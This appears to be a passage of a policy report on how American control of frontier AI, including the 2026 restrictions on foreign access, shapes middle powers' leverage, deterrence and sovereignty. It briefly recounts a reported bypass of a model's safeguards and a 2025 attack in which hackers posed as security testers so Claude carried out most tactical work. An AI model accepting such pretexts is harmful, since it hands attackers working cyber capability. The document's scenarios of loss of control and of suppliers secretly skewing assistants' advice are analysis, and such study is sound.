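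Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in early September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

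A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, since a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous until someone repairs them. The official also said, "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But the British institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch, so if the policy already existed then, it did not prevent that access.

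Early access gives testers a few extra weeks and lets them do things an ordinary customer cannot, such as running a model with its safeguards switched off to see what it is capable of. In July the institute and its American counterpart did this with leading American models, which they compared with a Chinese open-weight model. Without such access, British officials would have to rely more on what the companies and the American government told them about the risks.

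The White House reversed its position in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American, so hosting a leading laboratory did not give Britain secure access to its models.

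Britain regained its access without becoming noticeably more deferential. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the United Nations that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, while Trump wanted American companies largely to police themselves. The day after the *Telegraph* report, Narayan was due to give a speech saying that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But Britain regained its access by persuading the White House. It had no law or treaty under which it could demand access, and the White House could make the same request again.

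The September restriction was also more precise than the June one. In June the government could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, but in September it kept models from one foreign institute while customers elsewhere went on using them. It could do this because the companies gave the institute special access, which they could withhold separately. Any ally that negotiates privileged access to American models becomes easier to single out in the same way.

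By early December 2026, no second order like the June directive had become public. The United States instead influenced foreign access through requests, approved lists and the possibility of another order.

### Security measure or political pressure?

The administration said it had acted against Anthropic reluctantly. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Sacks said the method gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls with officials that the method did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to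 resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*).

Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that account rests on a single source.

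Critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a decision Anthropic was fighting in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, objected that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before its launch.

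The request to OpenAI weakens the case that the restrictions came only from a feud with Anthropic, because within two weeks the administration had also restricted a model of similar ability from a company it was not fighting. Anthropic's admission on 2 June that nobody had yet built adequate safeguards also makes the government's concern more credible. But hostility between Anthropic and the administration may partly explain why Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI only a request.

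There is little evidence that the United States was trying to pressure its allies. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been disproportionate but was certainly not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Washington asked nothing of any foreign government in return for lifting the order, and American customers lost the models too. By contrast, the cut in intelligence to Ukraine pushed Zelensky towards a ceasefire, and secondary sanctions drove European companies out of Iran.

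The allies were exposed to American power whatever the motive. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries that depend on American frontier AI could lose it whenever Washington chooses. Pettit would call this dependence domination. Carter and Kramer would also see a loss of freedom, because the order made further interference seem more likely. The government had shown it was willing to cut allies off and had found a legal tool that worked at least for a few weeks.

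Using that tool also had drawbacks. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. Another CEPA article describes European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese developers of open-weight models. American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to oppose broad bans. The narrower request about British testers cost them almost nothing in sales.

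### Producer states and dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, count only the United States and China as "producer states". They call all other countries "dependent states", though some depend on the producers more than others do. According to an index they cite from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The 50 highest-ranked models in the index all come from these two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski apply Farrell and Newman's theory to these figures and treat the June order as the closing of a chokepoint.

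They think this dependence differs from ordinary reliance on a foreign supplier, partly because a government can cut off access faster than any customer can buy a replacement. It can also restore access selectively, and might ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates accepted such conditions for American help with a huge AI data centre. But that deal mainly concerned chips and infrastructure, and no ally is known to have accepted similar conditions to regain access to a model in 2026.

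Woodward and Rogoyski's most worrying point is that a government obeying an American restriction could lose the best tools for protecting its hospitals while hackers go on using stolen accounts or open-weight models. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used ordinary access to Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers passed the attack off to the model as security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that this danger is mostly in the future, because attackers still succeed mainly through basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

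Few dependent states can become producers. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre often still relies on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the two producers is on a credible path to independent frontier AI, and recommend combining negotiated guarantees, domestic computing and open-weight models instead.

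They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, which shows that allies may pay heavily for independence even if nobody has threatened them. But a navigation satellite remains useful for many years after launch, whereas a European government that paid for one competitive AI model would soon have to pay much more for the next, because the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half a year.

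## Whether AI could remove the bargaining power middle powers still have

The American order of June 2026 took a product away from other countries but left most of their bargaining power intact. Britain and France still had nuclear missiles at sea, a Dutch company still made the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American companies still wanted customers in Japan and Brazil. Some researchers think a large enough lead in AI would make these advantages worthless. A country would first have to get far ahead in AI, then use its lead to overcome nuclear deterrence or outgrow every other economy. Experts disagree about each step.

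### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, describes how such a lead might arise and what it would mean for middle powers. It assumes no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and that AI systems take over the main bottlenecks in AI research. Progress in every strategically important technology then depends mainly on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The country with the best system also improves it fastest, so its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines such an advantage as one its holder could also keep indefinitely.

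A fixed delay between leader and follower might matter more as AI progress speeds up, because the same delay would mean a larger gap in capability. Suppose China is always six months behind the United States. If AI capability doubles every year, American systems are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has a single scale for measuring such doublings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought a lead of only a few months could be decisive in a rapid "intelligence explosion".

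Amadori and his co-authors expect the superpowers to race for this advantage. One might win and dominate the world permanently, or lose control of its AI, which could lead to human extinction. A superpower that saw it was about to lose might also attack its rival's AI programme and start a major war.

Middle powers could do little to stop the race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them against a dangerous AI project. According to the paper, such threats would be very shaky because the country would struggle to say exactly which step in the project would trigger an attack, and it could not escalate gradually.

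The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins. For this to work, the superpower must develop overwhelming AI first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. If each of these had an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be about a third. Even then, the middle power would keep its sovereignty only if the superpower chose to respect it, because nothing would force it to.

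Amadori and colleagues say the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" at that point. In the historical cases, weaker states usually had some recourse because the dominant power needed something from them or feared pushing them too far. Britain needed the Indian princes' support against the nationalists, and Moscow did not want to drive Sweden towards NATO by occupying Finland. A superpower with a decisive strategic advantage would have no rival to worry about, and its AI could replace whatever its allies had supplied, so an ally would have no way to make it return past help.

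The wager may still be better than the alternatives. A neutral middle power would also suffer if the superpowers fought or lost control of their AI, and the winner would owe it nothing. The conclusion that middle powers would have no recourse follows almost automatically from the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, since a state with such an advantage could overcome any opposition. The argument therefore depends on whether AI could produce one.

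*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it caused an extremely rapid leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence. The leap would have to be rapid because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superpower trying to dominate the others would likely provoke them to disable its AI, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If this is right, middle powers might avoid an all-powerful hegemon, but they would face the risk that sabotage led to war.

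### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI helps build AI are arguably visible, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful. They point out that most tests of AI's research ability use tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making a program run faster. AI has improved rapidly on these, but they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, where a researcher must decide which problem is worth solving and whether the answer is any good. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written.

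The two findings are compatible, because the slowest part of a job limits how much help the rest can give. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and people do the remainder at their old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the overall speed-up would be only fivefold. A runaway lead requires AI to take over the remaining 20 per cent as well, which is why Amadori and his co-authors make their prediction conditional on AI automating the bottlenecks.

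Rejected papers are fairly weak evidence about how close that is. An AI company can benefit from better experiments and faster engineering without producing anything a journal would accept. Models also improve so quickly that a failure in one round of tests may not recur in the next, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

A leader might pull away even without automated research. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI was, how widely they used it, and how much hardware and capital they had. In some scenarios the best AI directly accelerated AI progress, while in others a bloc used AI widely, earned more from it and invested the returns in further progress. The gap between blocs closed under some assumptions and grew irreversibly under others, and RAND considered many of the key factors deeply uncertain.

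### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

A country with far better AI would still have reason to fear an opponent that could destroy its cities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might remove that fear. An attacker could find and destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons (a "splendid first strike"), disable the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

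Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are very quiet, and the search could cover tens of millions of square miles. AI might help by combining faint clues from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that can pick up a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could extend the search, but they have limited endurance, and an opponent could sabotage sensors near its coast or mislead them with recordings of a submarine. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cited, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

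Trucks that carry nuclear missiles look easier for AI to find. Countries parade them in public, which provides pictures to train image-recognition systems, and intelligence agencies already collect more satellite data than their analysts can read. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. The defender could respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

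Missile defence has about half an hour to stop warheads travelling at around 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and an opponent could alter its missile tests to mislead any AI that learned from them. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

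A cyberattack on nuclear communications is the most uncertain threat. It might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find more weapons. But governments heavily protect these systems, and an attacker could not test its methods on the real network without appearing to start a war. Britain has also prepared for the loss of its government. Each missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

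Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive, but they worry about how quickly countries can adapt. If the United States made a breakthrough in analysing existing satellite data, its opponents might not be able to tell, whereas a vast network of underwater sensors would take years to build and be hard to hide. The defender may also need years to respond. Britain approved its next class of missile submarines in 2016 and does not expect the first to enter service until the early 2030s, while an intelligence agency could install better software in weeks. The United States had a temporary advantage of this kind during the Cold War. It became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but never good enough to attempt a disarming strike.

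### Fearon's reply, and its limits for small arsenals

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case that deterrence would survive, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either, even if it greatly surpasses human intelligence.

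A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to all work the first time. An attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent, so no AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make its behaviour unpredictable. If a submarine commander chose a route by tossing a coin in private, an AI could not predict the route because it would have no way to learn the result of the toss.

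Fearon also lists ways round a perfect missile defence. A country could smuggle small nuclear devices into an opponent's territory or release underwater drones near the opponent's ports. Russia has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, at least partly because it feared American missile defences. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could move them into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, beyond the reach of an opponent's anti-submarine forces. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat these measures, but regards that as fanciful.

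Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. Now its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger forces, has not made it disarm. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

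Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident and warns that a large AI lead could upset the nuclear balance. Fearon is more convincing about Russia and China, which have many weapons of several kinds, but his reply is less reassuring for Britain and France. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given submarine at sea. If each attempt were independent, the attacker would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines of a country with ten at sea, compared with 95 per cent for a country with one.

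Britain and France also have fewer ways to adapt. Neither has truck-mounted missiles or a lake the size of Superior, and Britain's only nuclear weapons are on its submarines. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but an attacker knows where their bases are. A missile defence built to stop North Korea would worry Britain and France more than Russia, because one British or French submarine carries a force closer in size to North Korea's than to Russia's. Both countries could build more submarines and decoys with enough warning, but neither seems likely to hide bombs in American cities.

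Minimum deterrence might still work, because the attacker would run a 5 per cent risk of losing several cities. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders did not think the public would accept it. Similar restraint could protect middle powers, though less dependably than nuclear-armed submarines.

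### States without nuclear weapons

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's reply does not directly apply to them. He expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against such countries. He guesses that it will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But if only one side had very capable AI, that side might disable the other's communications and sensors and win quickly.

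Hendrycks and colleagues call a similar possibility "subnuclear dominance". A country with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another's power grid and banks could subdue many opponents even if nuclear deterrence still held. Russia or China could respond with a nuclear threat, but Brazil has no nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, which would not help them if the United States were making the demands.

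These states could still benefit from nuclear deterrence between the superpowers. As long as China could retaliate against the United States, Washington would not have a decisive strategic advantage, and an American ally would have another great power to turn to. Few Japanese governments would welcome Chinese protection, but Washington might still treat Japan well to avoid pushing it closer to Beijing. Similarly, Finland gained room to trade in the 1960s and 1970s because Western governments did not want to push it closer to Moscow.

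Military superiority might also fail to produce obedience. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological advantages in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars after years of trying to impose its preferences. These cases are only partly reassuring for a rich middle power like Canada, which, unlike the Taliban, has to keep a modern banking system and electricity grid running.

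### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as speculative, considers whether the country leading in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

In ordinary times the relative size of economies changes slowly. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at 2 per cent a year, it stays eight times as large. This could change if AI and robots could do every kind of work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output and therefore still more workers. Forethought represents this with an equation in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

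$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here *Y* is output, *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *kY*, so an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast and the gap widens. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can apply only until land, energy or materials run short. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

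Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely behave more like a single economy. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A lead in AI would therefore first have to raise the American share above half. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to roughly 70 per cent.

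The leader would also need foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to recreate decades of work by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Forethought suggests that a leader growing very fast might accept a temporary loss of output to become self-sufficient, or threaten to do so to get better terms. This fits the view of Amadori and his co-authors that controlling a chokepoint gives a middle power only temporary leverage. That leverage might still be valuable if the most important decisions about AI came while it lasted.

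### How far AI's gains would spread

The outcome depends heavily on how fast the rest of the world grows. The effect is easiest to see with constant growth rates. If the leader starts with 26 per cent of world output and grows at a rate *g*, while everyone else grows at a rate *h*, the number of years until it reaches 99 per cent is

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.99/0.01}{0.26/0.74}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1+g}{1+h}\right)}$$

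| Leader's yearly growth | Yearly growth elsewhere | Leader's share after 10 years | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 78% | about 24 |
| 100% | 3% | 99.6% | about 8.5 |
| 30% | 20% | 44% | about 70 |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | never |

A leader growing at 30 per cent a year would dominate the world economy within a generation if other countries kept growing at 3 per cent. If the others reached 20 per cent, the leader would still have less than half of world output after ten years. None of these rows is a forecast. Output growing at 20 per cent a year for 70 years would end up several hundred thousand times as large, and something would surely interrupt that growth.

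Forethought expects many of AI's benefits to spread by default. Countries that are behind can copy inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI also needs factories, materials and physical labour, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany and could build more there. A later Forethought post adds that if several AI companies competed for such customers, the factory's owners might keep much of the profit.

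The US government could stop this by banning the sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. It would also be difficult to block spies and to prevent foreigners from taking robots apart to copy them. Forethought therefore thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

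A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how hard it would be for the leader to keep its research secret. It argues that once AI systems did all the sensitive research, no human employee would know the secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. Better AI would also protect the leader from hackers. These changes would make the research harder to steal, but they would not stop foreigners from copying products they had bought.

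The events of 2026 support both sides. The June order cut foreigners off from the best US AI within hours, but the United States lifted it within three weeks. Open-weight models were also only a few months behind on cybersecurity tasks. If AI progress became much faster, the same lag could leave foreigners with far weaker AI.

A middle power could become less important even while it grew richer. In the first row of the table, the rest of the world's output doubles in 24 years, yet its share of world output falls from 74 per cent to 1 per cent. Losing access to Japan's or Brazil's market would then hardly hurt the leader. But a country with a small share of output can still resist pressure. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output and still cannot force it to do much against its will. A country whose supplies the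 leader could not replace would also keep some leverage, however small its economy.

Forethought thinks the most likely route to this kind of dominance is for the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, to outgrow authoritarian countries together. Middle powers such as Japan and Britain would be on the winning side at first. But members producing just over half of the group's output could later exclude the others in the same way, and the United States might do so alone. Forethought thinks binding agreements or a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this. An ally that helped to exclude China would still give up the only other superpower it could turn to.

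### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations can change than by what AI can do. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would spread much like electricity or the internet, and that its use in safety-critical work could lag decades behind its invention.

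Fearon applies similar reasoning to weapons. An AI might produce a brilliant method for controlling drone swarms, but a country would still need to build factories, settle disputes over money and train its forces. He therefore thinks AI's most important military effect may be to help whichever country best reorganises its arms industry. South Korea, which already builds tanks and warships quickly, might gain more from a slightly inferior AI than a larger country would from the best one.

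If this view is right, a runaway lead is less likely, because other countries would have years to copy new technology and protect their forces. But slow institutions can also hurt the defender. If the leader's intelligence agencies adopted AI quickly while a middle power's navy took 15 years to replace its submarines, the delay would make the middle power less secure. Governments can also act much faster in an emergency than when they approve medicines. Kapoor and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that AI will transform whole economies within a few years, but a hegemon might need to transform only a few military organisations to gain an important advantage.

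Middle powers could lose bargaining power even if AI progress stopped well short of a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and his co-authors point out that the leading AI companies are based in the superpowers. If those companies came to do much of the work in a middle power's offices and factories, its government would have less leverage in any dispute with the country that controlled them. If American AI ran half of Canada's insurance, accounting and freight industries, for example, Canada might be richer and have as many soldiers and allies as before, but refusing an American demand would put much more of its economy at risk.

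## Whether AI would make control over other states more detailed

Past hegemons let weaker states run most of their own affairs partly because supervising them took many people. Britain used fewer than 200 political officers to oversee several hundred Indian states. Modern technology made it much easier to collect information, but people still had to interpret it. In 2014 the *Washington Post* revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was recording every phone call in one foreign country and keeping the recordings for 30 days. Analysts listened to only a fraction of 1 per cent of them, according to WRVO (2014). Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Collects the Whole Voice Conversation of an Entire Nation* attributes this to limited capacity.

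AI systems that can transcribe, translate and summarise could remove much of the limit on how closely a hegemon can monitor other states. But patrons have often failed to control their client states even when they knew what those states were doing.

### Why clients disobey

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of relying on someone who has different interests and whom you cannot fully observe. In *Proxy Wars*, Berman and Lake (2019) apply a version of this idea to "indirect control", in which a state (the patron, or principal) pursues its aims through a local government or armed group (the client, or agent).

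The patron cannot see everything the client does. A general who receives money to train 10,000 soldiers might train 6,000 and keep the rest of the money. The client also knows more about local politics. If its president says that land reform would bring down the government, the patron may not know whether this is true or an excuse to protect landowners.

A weak client can also benefit from its weakness, because a threat to cut off aid is hard to believe if the patron fears the client's collapse more than its disobedience. Biddle (2017) describes this as moral hazard, since the client fears punishment less when the patron promises support more firmly. Biddle calls the resulting gap between what the patron wants and what it gets "agency loss".

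### El Salvador, 1983

*The Forgotten Front*, by the political scientist Walter Ladwig, examines these problems in American support for governments fighting insurgents in the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador. Ladwig compares two strategies. Under inducement, the patron gives aid and public support freely and hopes that the client will follow its advice. Under conditionality, the client must do something specific to get the aid. According to a review by NDU Press (2018), clients almost always made the changes Washington wanted when aid was conditional, and never did when it was given freely.

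El Salvador's civil war killed about 75,000 people between 1979 and 1992. In Good Authority's 2016 interview *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*, Ladwig explains that President Carter attached conditions to American aid, but President Reagan's administration switched to inducement. By 1983 it could see this was failing. That December Vice President George H. W. Bush went to San Salvador and privately listed reforms the government had to make to keep receiving aid. Washington also wanted the government to remove particular officers it linked to death squads. Political reforms followed, and José Napoleón Duarte won the 1984 presidential election. The United States then dropped most of its conditions, reform stopped and political violence increased again.

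The United States had only 55 military advisers in El Salvador. It had about 16,000 in South Vietnam by the end of 1963, but had largely failed to make President Ngo Dinh Diem reform his government. Ladwig attributes the failure to inducement, or giving aid without conditions. More advisers to watch the government did not help much when Diem doubted that the United States would punish him.

Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, finds Ladwig's work on El Salvador compelling, but notes that only three of its 16 episodes involved inducement. Ucko adds that Congress and the White House often sent El Salvador conflicting messages, and that patrons can be wrong about what a client needs. In 1984, for example, American officials made the Salvadoran government adopt unpopular austerity measures. Thousands protested, and the economy grew by only 1 per cent between 1984 and 1989.

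AI could affect both detection and punishment. In simple terms, a client has reason to obey if

$$q \times c \times L > G$$

where *q* is the chance that the patron detects disobedience, *c* is the chance that it then carries out its threat, *L* is what the punishment would cost the client, and *G* is what the client gains by disobeying. Suppose disobedience is worth 5 to the client and losing all its aid would cost it 100. If the patron detects one breach in five and would cut off aid only one time in ten, the expected punishment is 2, so the client disobeys. Now suppose AI raises the chance of detection to 90 per cent and gives the patron a much smaller penalty, worth 10, that it would use 80 per cent of the time. The expected punishment rises to 7.2, and the client obeys. These numbers are invented, but they show how a patron could gain control by making its threats smaller.

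### Reading another country's records

Intelligence agencies already use AI to analyse information but disclose little about how. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) relies on leaks, procurement notices and official statements, mainly from Britain. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and can probably use it to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information.

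The NSA wants AI to help its analysts search very large amounts of data. Its cybersecurity chief predicts that tasks now taking days or weeks will be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Patel argues that using language models for this work erodes rules that protect Americans' civil liberties (2026, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*). Foreign officials already had much less protection under American law.

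No public evidence shows that any government uses AI to supervise another government's daily work, but the cost of reading what officials write would no longer be a serious obstacle. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials who each write 5,000 words a day, or 50 million words in total. Reading all of it would take more than 550 people, each reading 90,000 words a day. If an AI company charged $1 per 750,000 words, having AI read everything once would cost about $67 a day.

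Deciding what matters would be harder. Suppose the ministry produces a million documents, of which 100 would interest the patron, and an AI system classifies 99 per cent of documents correctly. It would find 99 of the important ones but also wrongly flag almost 10,000 others. Analysts or a better AI system would have to check everything it flagged. The client could make this harder by using its own AI to produce convincing reports of work that nobody had done.

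The patron would also need to obtain the documents. Skill at reading does not enable a language model to break encryption, although AI that finds software flaws could help spies get into a ministry's computers. Officials could still discuss the most sensitive matters in person.

### Granting and refusing AI services

A patron that controls AI services could punish a client state without ending their alliance or cutting off trade. American control over access became more precise during 2026. The June order against Anthropic cut off Americans too, but by September the US government was using lists of approved customers and had singled out one British institute.

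AI companies can already restrict customers by ownership and by task. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners were in China or other countries it did not serve, wherever the companies operated. AI developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making biological weapons, and use separate systems to detect misuse.

A government could eventually require companies to combine these methods for political purposes. An American supplier might let a foreign health ministry use its best model to schedule operations, but refuse to help the finance ministry design a tax on American technology companies. It could also secretly give the finance ministry a slightly worse model. Nothing public suggests that Washington or Beijing has asked a company to do this.

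Withholding AI services would be easier than imposing older penalties. When the United States wanted South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant in 1975, it threatened to withhold a $249 million reactor package and had to consider the effect on the alliance. The United States could withhold an AI service from one office for a week and then restore it, without either government needing to acknowledge a dispute.

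Secret penalties would have a weakness, because a client has to understand what it did wrong before it can change its behaviour. Ladwig found that conditions work best when the patron sets measurable goals and clear deadlines. A ministry that noticed its software getting worse but wasn't told why might blame the supplier and switch to another.

### Foreign assistants inside ministries

If a ministry did its work on a patron's computers, the patron could see that work without breaking into the ministry's systems. Governments already depend on foreign companies for some of their computing and AI. Privacy International cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report that Britain had hired Amazon's cloud business to host data for its intelligence agencies. In 2025 the British government introduced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also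 backed Stargate UK, an OpenAI project to run leading models on computers in Britain.

Customers of American suppliers can limit what Washington can read. They can encrypt stored files and keep the key, and their contracts can forbid the supplier to look at the contents. But an AI model normally has to process readable text, so encrypting stored files does not protect them while the model processes them. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, also lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

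Most AI assistants in government still summarise meetings, search documents and write first drafts. If ministries came to rely on them for policy advice, the supplier could influence decisions as well as observe them. An assistant asked for five ways to regulate cloud companies might leave out the one its maker disliked most. British Residents gained influence by advising princes on whom to appoint as chief minister, but a minister using a foreign assistant might not realise that its advice reflected a foreign government's preferences.

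Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries relying on foreign AI could lose practical control over systems central to defence, health and industry. Depending on an American AI assistant would give the American government an opportunity to interfere, but would not by itself cause that loss. Whether the government interfered would depend on its laws, its suppliers' cooperation and the risk of being caught.

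### Two experiments on persuasion

A hegemon might also try to change what foreign voters want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, comparing leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader.

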